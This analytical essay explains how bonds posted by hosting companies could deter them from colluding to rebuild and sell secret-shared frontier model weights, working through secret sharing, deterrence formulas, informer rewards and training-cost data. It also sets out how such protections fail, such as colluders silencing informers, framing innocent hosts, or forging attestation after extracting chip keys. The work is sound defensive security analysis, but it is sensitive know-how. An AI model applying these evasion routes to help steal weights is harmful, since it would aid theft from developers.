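# Sizing collateral bonds to deter theft of frontier model weights

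## How weights are split among hosts and what a bond would secure

A collateral bond against model theft is money that a company sets aside before it takes custody of part of an AI model, and forfeits if someone proves that it helped leak the model. The proposal combines a cryptographic technique for dividing a secret among several keepers with the much older practice of requiring a deposit from someone whose conduct is hard to watch. A developer can divide a frontier model, one of the most capable models, among several hosting companies so that none of them has a usable copy. If enough of those companies cooperate, however, they can reassemble the model and sell it. The bond is meant to make them lose more than they would gain from the sale.

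### Weights and other companies' machines

A language model answers a prompt by doing a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the many billions of numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them until the model's answers are good, so much of what a developer spends on a model goes toward producing one large file of weights. Anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer.

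Once model weights have been copied, no one can take them back. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has observed that developers who publish their weights cannot rescind access afterwards, and that hostile users can remove a model's safeguards by further training. The same is true after a theft. A court may order the thief to delete the file, but no one can verify that the last copy is gone. The developer also cannot disable stolen weights the way it could change a stolen password, because the weights work on their own.

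Developers run their models on other companies' machines mostly because they do not own enough themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among its suppliers. Anthropic also plans data centers of its own (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), but leases on this scale will keep much of its computing on other companies' premises for years. Encryption and access controls restrict a host's access to the weights on the machines it rents out. But the host still controls the building,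 the staff and the hardware, so a developer may reasonably want a safeguard that works even if one host is dishonest.

### One number, five hosts

Secret sharing is such a safeguard. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard scheme in 1979, and an example with one small number shows how it works.

Suppose the secret is 42. All the arithmetic runs on a clock with 101 positions, so that after 100 comes 0 again. The developer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100, say 17 and 5, and writes down the curve

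f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

The secret is the height of the curve at x = 0. Host 1 receives the height at x = 1, host 2 the height at x = 2, and so on. For instance, the sum at x = 3 is 138, which is 37 on this clock.

| Host | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 37 | 89 | 50 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three hosts can calculate its value at x = 0. Hosts 1, 2 and 3 compute 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59, and adding 101 gives 42. Hosts 3, 4 and 5 use different multipliers and compute 10 × 37 − 15 × 89 + 6 × 50 = −665, and adding 101 seven times again gives 42.

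Two hosts learn nothing about the secret by combining their shares. With 64 and 96, hosts 1 and 2 can reduce the recovery formula to "the secret is host 3's share plus 5". But host 3's share could be any number from 0 to 100, and because the developer drew the coefficients at random, 64 and 96 give no evidence about which number it is. More computing power would not help the two hosts narrow it down.

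The developer repeats the procedure for each number in the weight file, using fresh random coefficients each time, so every share is as large as the original file. A design that needs less storage encrypts the file once and splits only the short key into shares. A thief then needs the key and one copy of the encrypted file. Cutting the file into five plain pieces would take even less storage, but each host could read its own piece, and the loss of any one host would destroy the model. With a threshold of 3 of 5, the developer can still recover the whole file if two hosts fail or disappear.

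Storing split weights is easier than running the model on them. Answering a user's question requires multiplying by the weights, so the hosts must either bring their shares together inside a protected machine or compute jointly without revealing them. Cryptographic methods for such joint computation exist. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) judge the overhead of these methods prohibitive for large models and propose a less demanding substitute, described below.

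### The assumption that nobody colludes

The scheme assumes that no three of the five companies will pool their shares. Any three that do can recover the weights with the same formula the developer uses, and the other two hosts need not take part or notice. Five hosts can form ten groups of three, five groups of four and one group of five, so the assumption has to hold for sixteen possible coalitions.

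Cryptographic protocols often make assumptions of this type, but Weinberg (2025) points out that they are hard to secure in practice when participants can earn money by colluding. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyze a similar problem in *When One Leak Pays Forever*. On some blockchains, a committee jointly holds the key to pending transactions, and any k of its n members can sell early access to a trader who profits by acting first. The sale stays profitable for as long as the key works. A blockchain's designers can limit the damage by issuing a new key every few minutes or hours, because the old key cannot open new transactions. A model's developer can reshuffle the shares that honest hosts hold but cannot make a reassembled copy stop working, and the copy loses value only as newer models overtake it. A bond on weights therefore has to exceed the model's entire remaining value at the time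 of the leak.

### The parties to a bond and its life cycle

The arrangement involves the developer, the hosts, an outside buyer who might pay for the weights, and an arbiter who decides whether a leak occurred and who took part. The arbiter could be a court, an arbitration panel or, for facts a computer can check, a program on a blockchain.

Before receiving its share, a host posts the bond by placing money or other assets where it cannot withdraw them alone, such as with a bank acting as escrow agent or in a blockchain contract. It might also draw on restaking pools, which reuse cryptocurrency already pledged to secure another network. The bond stays in place while the host holds the share, and may earn some interest. If the developer comes to believe that the weights have leaked, it files a claim with evidence. If the arbiter finds against a host, the host forfeits the bond (blockchain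 users call this slashing). Otherwise the host gets its money back, but only some time after it returns its share, because a leak may come to light later. Hosts can leave on fairly short notice. For example, Cape Fear Advisors report that either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

Who receives the forfeited money makes no difference to a host deciding whether to cheat. But if the developer receives it, the developer has a reason to allege leaks that never happened, and hosts will want an arbiter whom the developer does not pay.

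The arbiter cannot treat a published share as proof that its holder leaked it. In the example above, once hosts 1, 2 and 3 have recovered the curve, they can compute the shares of hosts 4 and 5, which are 89 and 50. They could then publish host 4's share and accuse host 4 of the theft. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019) describes a deposit scheme for holders of shared cryptographic keys that, for this reason, does not accept a participant's secret share as evidence against that participant. The scheme also covers a host that has forfeited its deposit but still holds a share and has nothing further to lose. It makes that share public and continues with one fewer holder and a threshold one lower. Applied to weights, this would turn a 3-of-5 arrangement into 2-of-4, so only two of the remaining hosts would need to collude. A developer would do better to issue new shares to the remaining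 hosts and have them delete the old ones.

Faust, Lizurej and Mielniczuk have worked on a form of secret sharing "with snitching", in which any illegal attempt to rebuild the secret generates evidence that someone can use to fine the cheaters. IACR (2025), the international association of cryptologists, summarizes a version in which a blockchain contract acts as judge. The guarantee holds only as long as no large group of participants trust one another. That condition is more likely to hold among anonymous strangers than among five companies, three of which may have done business together for years. Weinberg proposes letting a colluder submit a cryptographic proof against its partners, so that each has to fear the others. The same work describes a countermeasure, "smart collusion", in which the colluders bind themselves with something like a blockchain contract.

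A bond differs from an ordinary commercial penalty clause mainly in timing, because the host puts up the money in advance. Under a penalty clause, the host only promises to pay if it leaks the weights. To collect, the developer must sue and win, and the host must still have the money. A host that owes more than it owns is judgment-proof, so doubling the penalty does nothing to deter it. Courts in many common-law countries refuse to enforce a penalty they consider out of proportion to the interest it protects, and they might object to a very large bond forfeiture for the same reason.

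Insurance works differently because it compensates the victim. If a developer insures its weights and a coalition of hosts sells them, the insurer pays the developer, and the hosts may keep their proceeds unless the insurer recovers the loss from them. Insurance therefore helps the developer but does little to deter theft. For the same reason, a host must not be able to insure its bond against forfeiture, since the loss would then fall on an insurer that had no part in the decision to cheat.

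### Nearest existing arrangements

No frontier developer is widely known to have required such a bond from its hosts. Hosting contracts are largely confidential, so one could include this requirement without outsiders knowing. Developers and researchers have mostly published technical approaches to weight theft.

The most recent of these efforts is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for models that run on a customer's own infrastructure. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in hardware-isolated environments, released it in September 2026. The weights travel encrypted. The model's builder and a custodian sign a policy that lists the approved software and hardware, as OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. To run the model, a machine must send signed evidence of its state, which its chips produce in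 reply to a single-use challenge. If the evidence matches the policy, a key service releases the decryption key to that machine alone. The machine must renew its permission at set intervals or stop serving the model and wipe the key.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the 91 checks in the public test suite use synthetic evidence. A more serious limit, which Pogorelec also notes, is that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorized chip or from an attacker who has physically extracted the chip's key. A host has the physical access needed to extract it. Siddique adds that if approved software has a function for exporting the weights, approval does not remove it. A developer could sensibly use both the manifest and a bond,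 since the manifest makes theft harder and a bond would make it less profitable.

Long and colleagues consider a different setting, in which many participants train and run a model together and each handles one block of consecutive layers. A participant could collect every block by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, neighboring participants regularly multiply the outgoing weights of one block by a random matrix and the incoming weights of the next block by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so the model's answers stay the same, but a block copied before a change will not fit a neighbor copied after it. On two small open models, of about half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 rounds of this had almost no effect on the quality of predictions. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time and 10% to memory use. An attacker who joined mismatched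 blocks and retrained the result still needed at least 60% of the computation required to train from scratch.

These are single-machine simulations, and the scheme assumes that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. Five large hosts would not fit those assumptions. A coalition that holds every block at the same moment can combine them directly, because they already match. The method prevents slow theft by a single outsider but not simultaneous theft by insiders, so a bond would have to deter the insiders.

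*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) aims to let developers distribute a model openly and still get paid for its use. Its method embeds identifying fingerprints in the model, and the paper mentions collateral as one way to hold users to their license. That collateral secures payment from people who already have a working model. A host's bond would secure the model against outsiders getting a working copy at all, which is worth more than the payments.

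### The running example

In the example used from here on, there are five hosts, any three of which can rebuild the model. A coalition's gain depends on the buyer value V, the most that any buyer would pay it for the weights. No such sale of a frontier model has been publicly observed, so the example uses three test values, $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. These are chosen to cover a wide range and are not estimates. If three hosts split the proceeds evenly, each would receive about $333 million, $3.3 billion or $33 billion. A bond deters them only if they expect to lose at least as much as they would gain.

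## The condition a bond must meet

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968, in an essay later reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In this account, an offender gains Y from the offense and, with probability p, is caught and suffers a penalty worth f. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, the offender goes ahead if the expected utility is positive and refrains if it is not. For someone who cares only about the average outcome in money, the offense is worth Y − pf, so the penalty deters when pf is at least Y. If a thief stands to gain $100 and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $400. A large penalty can therefore make up for a low chance of detection, provided the offender can pay it, which is why a bond is collected beforehand.

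In this simple form, the rule covers one offender and one gain. But a sale of weights takes several hosts, and the buyer can keep using the weights for years. Lin and colleagues extend the rule to cover both complications in their work on committees that share a key.

### What one leak is worth

Lin and colleagues divide time into rounds. In a blockchain a round might last a few minutes, and for weights it could be a month or a year of use. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a penalty deters a coalition S if and only if

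κ(S) ≥ sup Λₜ(S), where Λₜ(S) = Σ δ^(r−t) vᵣ(S), summed over the rounds r in Rₛ(t).

The left side, κ(S), is the loss that the coalition bears for leaking, valued at the moment of the leak. On the right, vᵣ(S) is what the coalition can earn from the buyer's access in round r, and Rₛ(t) is the set of rounds that a leak at time t opens to the buyer. The discount factor δ, which is at most 1, reduces the value of later rounds because money that arrives later is worth less. Λₜ(S) is the present value of what the coalition can earn from all the rounds that a leak at time t opens. The coalition can choose when to leak, so the penalty κ(S) must cover the largest of these values over all t, denoted by "sup".

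The proof uses the model's assumption that a leak ends the coalition's part in the arrangement, so its payoff depends only on when it leaks, if ever. A leak at time t is worth Λₜ(S) − κ(S). If this is zero or less for every t, no plan is profitable. If it is positive for some t, the coalition can profit by behaving honestly until then and leaking.

The penalty needed to deter a leak grows with the number of rounds the leaked key opens. Lin and colleagues give an example in which one round is worth $50,000 and δ is 0.95. The penalty must be $50,000 if the key works for a single round, about $185,000 if it works for four, and $1 million ($50,000 divided by 1 − 0.95) if it works forever. Blockchain designers can lower the required penalty by changing keys more often.

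A developer has no such choice, because stolen weights belong to the case that Lin and colleagues call fully reusable, in which one leak compromises every later round. Refreshing the shares stops a thief who obtains one share this year and two more the next, because old and new shares cannot be combined, but it does not affect a copy that three hosts have already rebuilt. The buyer continues to gain from that copy until the weights become obsolete.

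Obsolescence can greatly shrink the sum. Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen model is worth $5.5 billion a year to its buyer and that the discount factor δ is 0.9 per year. If the model never aged, its value would be 5.5/(1 − 0.9), or $55 billion. Now suppose that newer models have an even chance of making it worthless at the end of each year. Lin and colleagues allow for reuse that ends at a random time, which in this example amounts to halving the discount factor to 0.45. The value falls to 5.5/(1 − 0.45), or $10 billion. An error in the assumed pace of AI progress could therefore distort the bond as much as an error in the yearly earnings.

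If a model loses value gradually, a leak is most profitable when the model is new. The bond must therefore be largest on the day the hosts receive their shares, and the developer could release part of it later. From here on, V stands for the maximum value of the whole discounted sum.

Hosts may also hold shares of several models at once, including older ones that are still useful. A coalition could sell all the models in one transaction, and if a single bond covered them, the coalition would forfeit it only once. The bond must cover the models' combined value, or the developer must require a separate bond for each.

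### The bond for three of five

The condition so far treats the loss as certain. Proposition 5.1 of the same paper accounts for uncertain detection by replacing κ(S) with p(S) × f(S), the probability of exposure times the fine, as in Becker's rule. The result is exact for risk-neutral coalitions and assumes that nothing they do after the leak changes p(S).

Corollary 4.8 divides the requirement among the hosts. If every host posts the same amount d, a coalition of m hosts has m × d at stake. Writing λₘ for the most that m hosts can gain from a leak, the smallest sufficient amount is

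d* = max λₘ/m, taken over every m from k to n.

With weights, a fourth or fifth accomplice adds nothing to what the buyer will pay, so λₘ equals V for every coalition large enough to rebuild the model. The ratios for three, four and five hosts are V/3, V/4 and V/5. The smallest coalition is therefore the hardest to deter, because it shares the same gain with fewer bonds at risk. Allowing for uncertain detection, each host's bond B must be at least

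B = V/(kp).

With test values of V = $10 billion and p = 0.5, each of the five hosts posts 10/(3 × 0.5), or $6.7 billion, for a total of $33.3 billion. If three hosts sell the weights, they share $10 billion and put $20 billion of bonds at risk. They lose the bonds half the time, so their average loss is also $10 billion. The formula therefore gives the break-even bond, and a cautious developer would ask for more.

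There is little evidence on which to base p. IACR notes that a leak through a hidden channel is often impossible to detect, unlike open misbehavior in a blockchain protocol. *TEEBFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025), which models collusion among cloud providers, borrows an estimate that authorities catch price-fixing cartels with a probability of 13% to 17% a year. The comparison is loose, because a cartel has to keep meeting and setting prices, whereas hosts need to rebuild the weights only once. Still, it suggests that a p of 0.5 may be high. p also depends on how long the bond stays in place, since only proof that arrives before the host gets its money back counts.

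| Buyer value V | Each bond, p = 0.5 | All five | Each bond, p = 0.15 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.67 billion | $3.3 billion | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| $10 billion | $6.7 billion | $33.3 billion | $22.2 billion | $111 billion |
| $100 billion | $66.7 billion | $333 billion | $222 billion | $1,111 billion |

The bonds total (n/k) × (V/p), so adding hosts without changing the threshold makes the scheme more expensive. With seven hosts and a threshold of three, each bond is still $6.7 billion in the middle case, but the total rises to $46.7 billion. Raising the threshold reduces the cost. Requiring four of five hosts lowers each bond to $5 billion and the total to $25 billion. Requiring all five lowers them to $4 billion and $20 billion, but that arrangement stops working as soon as one host fails.

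In the example, asking more of some hosts than of others cannot lower the total bond. Each of the ten groups of three hosts needs at least $20 billion at stake, which adds up to $200 billion. Each host belongs to six of those groups, so this sum counts every bond six times, and the five bonds must total at least $33.3 billion however the developer divides them. Uneven bonds can raise the total. If one host can post no more than $2 billion, for instance, the other four must post $9 billion each, and the total becomes $38 billion. For the general case, Lin and colleagues set up a linear program, a method for finding the cheapest set of bonds that leaves every coalition with enough to lose.

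### What the evidence proves

The formula assumes that a successful claim costs every member of the coalition its bond, but the evidence may implicate only one member. Lin and colleagues cite methods that trace a leaked decryption program to one member of the group that produced it. The snitching scheme of Faust and colleagues is also designed to produce proof against a cheater, and that proof might not reveal the accomplices.

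If the developer can prove the guilt of only one host, a coalition of three risks one bond instead of three. The hosts can agree beforehand to share that loss, so it doesn't matter which of them is caught. The condition becomes pB ≥ V, and the required bond triples. For V = $10 billion and p = 0.5, each host must post $20 billion and the five together $100 billion. More generally, the bond must be at least V divided by the average number of bonds the coalition would forfeit after a leak.

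A developer could also write a contract under which all five hosts forfeit their bonds if a leak is proved, whoever was responsible. The bonds of the two hosts outside the coalition do not add to the deterrent, because the coalition does not lose that money. But the arbiter needs to establish only that the weights got out, which is more likely to be proved than the guilt of particular companies. If the chance of proving a leak is 0.8, again a test value, and the chance of proving who did it is 0.5, the required bond falls from $6.7 billion to 10/(3 × 0.8), or $4.2 billion.

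The next table gives the bond per host under each rule, with the total for five hosts in parentheses.

| Buyer value V | Proof against all three culprits (p = 0.5) | Proof against one culprit (p = 0.5) | All hosts forfeit on proof of a leak (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.67 billion ($3.3 billion) | $2 billion ($10 billion) | $0.42 billion ($2.1 billion) |
| $10 billion | $6.7 billion ($33.3 billion) | $20 billion ($100 billion) | $4.2 billion ($20.8 billion) |
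| $100 billion | $66.7 billion ($333 billion) | $200 billion ($1,000 billion) | $41.7 billion ($208 billion) |

Collective forfeiture looks cheap in this comparison, but innocent hosts lose money under it and will want compensation for the risk. A host that learns of a leak by three others also has a reason to keep quiet, because it would forfeit its own bond by reporting the leak. This lowers the chance of proof that made the rule attractive. The leak could also come from the developer, which trained the model and presumably still has a complete copy that its own employees or an intruder could steal. A copy of the weights on a stranger's server therefore does not show that any host was involved. The developer could fingerprint the version it gives to the hosts, but it made that version too and could leak it.

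### Why the buyer's price matters and the owner's loss does not

A coalition weighs its bonds against what it would receive, regardless of the harm to the developer. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $50 billion in lost business, but no buyer would pay more than $2 billion for weights that it must use in secret. A bond sized for $2 billion deters the sale. A government, however, might pay far more for a model than the developer could ever earn from it, and then a bond equal to the developer's whole loss would be too small. A developer that wants compensation for its loss needs insurance or a damages clause, sized separately.

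If a coalition sells the weights only once, V is at most the buyer's own benefit, since, as Lin and colleagues point out, even competing buyers pay no more than the surplus they expect. But a coalition can copy the file and sell it several times. If the buyers do not compete with one another, each may pay its full price, and V should then be the sum of these payments. If they do compete, the prospect of a second sale reduces what the first buyer will pay, and a coalition cannot easily promise to sell only once. Another group of three among the same five hosts might also sell first. Lin and colleagues leave the full analysis of such a race open, so a developer cannot safely lower its estimate of V because of it. A host may also want the weights for itself, particularly if it has spare chips or develops its own models. In that case V is at least what the coalition could earn by running the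 model.

A buyer could defeat the scheme by promising to repay any bonds that the hosts forfeit, but this makes sense only if the weights are worth more to the buyer than the expected repayment. The hosts would then have nothing to lose, because the buyer would have taken over their risk. In the middle case, the buyer would owe $20 billion with probability one half, or $10 billion on average. A buyer who values the weights at $10 billion or less has no reason to make this offer. A buyer who values them at $15 billion does, and could also pay the hosts up to $5 billion to take part.

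The bond therefore sets a minimum price for the weights, equal to pkB. Without a bond, and leaving aside other penalties, any three hosts could profitably sell the weights for a small sum. With a bond, a buyer has to commit at least $10 billion, either as an ordinary payment or as a guarantee. This stops every buyer who values the weights below that price, but not buyers who value them well above it. If the developer underestimates V, the bond raises the buyer's costs but does not prevent the sale.

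Reimbursement also removes a margin of safety that a developer might otherwise count on. A host may fear a 50% chance of losing $6.7 billion more than a certain loss of $3.3 billion, so a smaller bond might be enough to deter it. If a wealthy buyer agrees to cover the loss, the host's caution no longer matters. The host must still believe that the buyer will keep its promise, which no court is likely to enforce. A private buyer might have to set aside $20 billion to convince the host, while a government might be able to rely on its reputation.

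### Extractable prizes and unequal sanctions

The model by Shamis and colleagues resembles the running example. Its main case has five cloud providers, any three of which can together break the system. Each provider runs programs in protected areas of its chips, but the researchers assume that anyone with physical access can extract the secrets inside. Security therefore depends on the sanctions providers would face for colluding, mainly a fall in share price, fines and lost customers. Providers do not have to post a deposit.

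Shamis and colleagues distinguish the total value that a system protects from the part that thieves can extract before someone notices. For example, a group that secretly learned of stock market orders in advance could profit from incoming trades only until traders became suspicious and withdrew, so it could not take the value of the whole market. The paper sets the extractable part at 6% of the total, the chance of detection at 0.15, and the sanction at $135 billion per provider, which is 7.5% of the market value of a $1.8 trillion company. With these figures, collusion among three providers becomes profitable only when the system protects more than about $1.19 trillion.

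This reassuring number is smaller for weights, because a coalition that delivers the file delivers all of its value. The same formula gives about $71 billion when the extractable part is 100% and everything else is unchanged, which is more than the middle test value and less than the largest. Even that may be too high, because the estimated 7.5% fall comes largely from companies that suffered a breach. Shamis and colleagues reasonably expect a worse fall for deliberate theft, but nobody has observed one at a company of this size. A smaller host, or one without public shareholders, has much less to lose.

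Such losses can still reduce the required bond. Lin and colleagues count legal penalties, lost business and damage to reputation in κ(S) along with any deposit. If proof of a leak would cost each host L in other ways, the required bond is B = V/(kp) − L. With L at $5 billion, the bond in the middle case falls from $6.7 billion to $1.7 billion.

The two models also differ on what happens to the proceeds. In the formula V/(kp), the coalition keeps the buyer's money even if the claim against it succeeds. Shamis and colleagues assume that a coalition gets the prize only if it escapes detection. This lowers the required sanction per host to (1 − p)V/(kp), which is $3.3 billion in the middle case, half the earlier figure. A buyer of stolen weights would probably pay on delivery, and proving the theft might take months or years, by which time the money could be out of reach. But a court could order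 a large company to hand over an equal sum from its other assets. The larger bond is safer because it does not depend on recovering the proceeds. The choice matters much less at a detection rate of 0.15, where the smaller bond is 85% of the larger one.

When sanctions are unequal, a coalition recruits the hosts with the least to lose. Shamis and colleagues divide the prize equally, so in their model collusion fails if, among the three hosts with the smallest bonds, the one with the most to lose refuses. The equal split can make a scheme look safer than it is. Suppose the three smallest bonds are $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion, with V = $10 billion, p = 0.5 and proceeds that the hosts keep. An equal split gives each host $3.3 billion, and the third declines because it expects to lose $4 billion. But if the others offer it $5 billion and keep $2.5 billion each, all three come out ahead,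 since the other two expect to lose only $1 billion and $2 billion. When hosts can pay one another, the right test is the one Lin and colleagues use, which adds the three smallest bonds and compares the expected loss on the total with V.

Shamis and colleagues include a deterrent that the formula leaves out. A host cannot leak alone, so it has to approach at least two others, and any of them might inform the developer. On the paper's figures, these approaches alone carry a detection risk of about 10%, whether or not the plan succeeds, and a host that expects the others to refuse has no reason to take that risk. A developer could strengthen this deterrent by making the bond forfeitable for soliciting a leak as well as for taking part in one.

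*F3B* (Zhang, Merino and colleagues, 2022), a design that keeps blockchain transactions secret until their order is final, has a simpler condition. Each member of a committee locks up collateral c and earns a return of ac for its work. If t members can break the secrecy together, their gain must stay below (1 + a)ct, the total collateral and earnings they would lose. With a 5% return, three hosts and a gain of $10 billion, each host must post about $3.2 billion. This is well below $6.7 billion, mainly because the condition doesn't include the probability of detection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that secret collusion is hard to detect, and propose giving the forfeited collateral to whoever proves it.

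### Paying a member to expose the coalition

A reward of this type could reduce the bond because coalition members know about the leak and may be able to prove it. If one comes forward, the developer does not have to rely on outside detection.

*Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* describes a scheme in which any participant can report to the escrow service that a group has rebuilt the secret. The reporter submits the secret as proof, and the service checks it against public data. All participants then forfeit their deposits. The service pays the reporter k − 1 deposits, where k is the threshold, and destroys the rest. With a threshold of three, the reporter gets its own bond back plus one more. In the paper's model it also gives up its share of the prize, so reporting pays better than silence once a bond exceeds V/3. In the middle case that is $3.3 billion, whatever the chance of outside detection.

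The paper's formal guarantee has a stricter condition, because it allows for side payments and for owners who control several shares. The prize must be smaller than (k − 2)/2 deposits. In the paper's lottery example, 226 of 250 participants must cooperate, and deposits of 10,000 each, or 1% of the value at stake, protect a pool of 1,000,000. With a threshold of three, the same condition requires each host to post more than twice V, or over $20 billion. Deposits in the lottery are low because it has many participants, and a developer is unlikely to find hundreds of companies able to host a frontier model.

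A host that helps steal weights can take its share of the sale price and report the leak afterwards, whereas exposing a lottery fraud before the draw destroys the prize. Once the buyer has paid, each of the three hosts has an expected loss of pB if all stay silent. A rule that returned the first reporter's own bond, and paid nothing more, would remove that host's loss, so each would want to report before the others did. If one always does, the group loses two bonds for certain, and a bond of V/2 is enough, which is $5 billion per host and $25 billion in all. Without the rule, the bond per host is $6.7 billion at p = 0.5 and $22.2 billion at p = 0.15, so the rule is most useful where outsiders rarely discover leaks.

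All of this depends on the hosts distrusting each other. If the three trust each other to stay silent, bonds of $5 billion each and a detection rate of 0.5 give them a combined average loss of $7.5 billion, which is less than their gain of $10 billion.

A larger reward does not solve this problem and can create another, since hosts that trust each other can choose one member to report and then share the payment. With bonds of $6.7 billion each, three colluding hosts have $20 billion at stake. If the reporter receives more than $10 billion, including its own bond, the group loses less than the $10 billion it earned from the sale. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) sets the reward for an informer at everything in the contract. If a developer did this with five hosts, the three could sell the weights for $10 billion, report themselves and collect all five bonds. They would gain $23.3 billion,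 including $13.3 billion from the two innocent hosts. The same paper points out that colluders cannot use a side contract to make an informer give up the reward, because the informer can have it paid to a new account that nobody connects with the contract. This does not protect the developer from hosts that trust each other enough to share the reward without a contract.

Colluders can also punish informers. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the idea of smart collusion, starts with a mechanism in which each participant's deposit is slightly larger than its share of the gain. A single report costs everyone the deposit and earns the reporter slightly more than one share. For three hosts dividing $10 billion, this implies a bond of just over $3.3 billion each. The colluders can counter this by depositing money with each other under a contract that destroys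 it if anyone reports. The paper proves that no reward scheme withstands this tactic if the private deposits are large enough. If t members must collude and each has posted D with the system's designer, private deposits of (t − 1)D each are enough to silence them. The paper's best mechanism withstands private deposits up to roughly that amount. A hundred colluders would therefore need private deposits 99 times as large as their official ones, while three hosts would need deposits only twice as large, about $6.7 billion each.

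The risk of framing innocent hosts further limits rewards. Three colluding hosts can compute the other two shares. If the arbiter accepted a share as evidence against its holder, they could sell the weights and then claim the innocent hosts' bonds as a reward. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* avoids this by penalizing all participants, but its proof of collusion works only if no one knew the secret beforehand. Its participants ensure this by generating the secret jointly. A developer already knows its own weights, so it could produce the proof even if no hosts had colluded.

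A partial remedy is for the hosts to jointly generate a decryption key that the developer never sees. The developer encrypts the weights with the matching public key. Anyone who later presents the private key shows that at least three hosts pooled their shares, but not which hosts did so.

Gong, Kate and colleagues examine this problem in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, for a rule that rewards the first reporter and penalizes everyone else. With a threshold of three, the rule works if at least two members of every possible coalition care about money, because each then fears that the other will report first. If two hosts would leak whatever the penalty, perhaps because a government controls them, a third can join them, report the leak and keep its bond, while the two innocent hosts lose theirs.

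Gong and colleagues prove that a developer can rule out penalties on innocent hosts only by restricting which groups can rebuild the secret. In one of their examples, only seven of the 35 possible groups of three among seven hosts can rebuild it, and any two hosts belong to exactly one of those groups. If two members report, the arbiter can work out who the third was. This scheme protects less against failures, since losing three hosts can make the secret unrecoverable, whereas an ordinary three-of-seven scheme survives the loss of four. With five hosts, there can be at most two groups of three if no pair of hosts may belong to both, and the two groups must share one host. If that host failed, the other four could not recover the weights.

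## What the weights cost to make and what they earn

The bonds calculated so far start from test values of V. Business data can narrow the range for one kind of buyer, a company that wants to make money from the weights. Such a buyer would pay no more than it could earn from the model, and less if it could get an equivalent model more cheaply. The cost of making a model and the income from selling it are therefore both relevant to V. The evidence on both improved in 2026, because several AI developers had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public.

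### The final training run and the research before it

A developer produces a model in one long final training run on thousands of chips. Before that run, it pays for smaller experiments, artificially generated training data and models it never releases. Published training costs often cover only the final run.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separate spending on final training runs from other research computing at three companies. Epoch AI, the research organization that published the comparison, had already estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

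| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The last column covers all the models a company released, so a single run cost less. MiniMax and Z.ai did not disclose what their final runs cost. Denain and Wu estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations that went into each model:

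cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

For most models, the calculation uses the peak speed of an H800 chip, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Utilization, the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice, is assumed to be 15% to 35% for the main phase of training and lower for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores. A chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. The calculation is repeated 50,000 times with random values for the uncertain inputs. Each period's spending is matched with models released one quarter later, because companies pay for research before they release its results.

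The MiniMax figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12%, although this is somewhat too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Three companies are a small sample, but all three spent less than a quarter of their research computing budget on final runs.

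The same formula gives a rough price for a larger run. Epoch AI lists Elon Musk's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 25% utilization, that takes about 560 million chip-hours, which cost $1.3 billion at $2.25 each. Across Denain and Wu's main ranges, the cost runs from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts lower figures from Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The most expensive run in that chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4 in 2023. Those estimates count energy and wear on the hardware, in 2023 dollars, while the formula uses market rents. A buyer that has to rent its chips would pay something closer to the formula's figure.

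Total spending on computing is far larger. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year and that its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would reach $50 billion in 2026.

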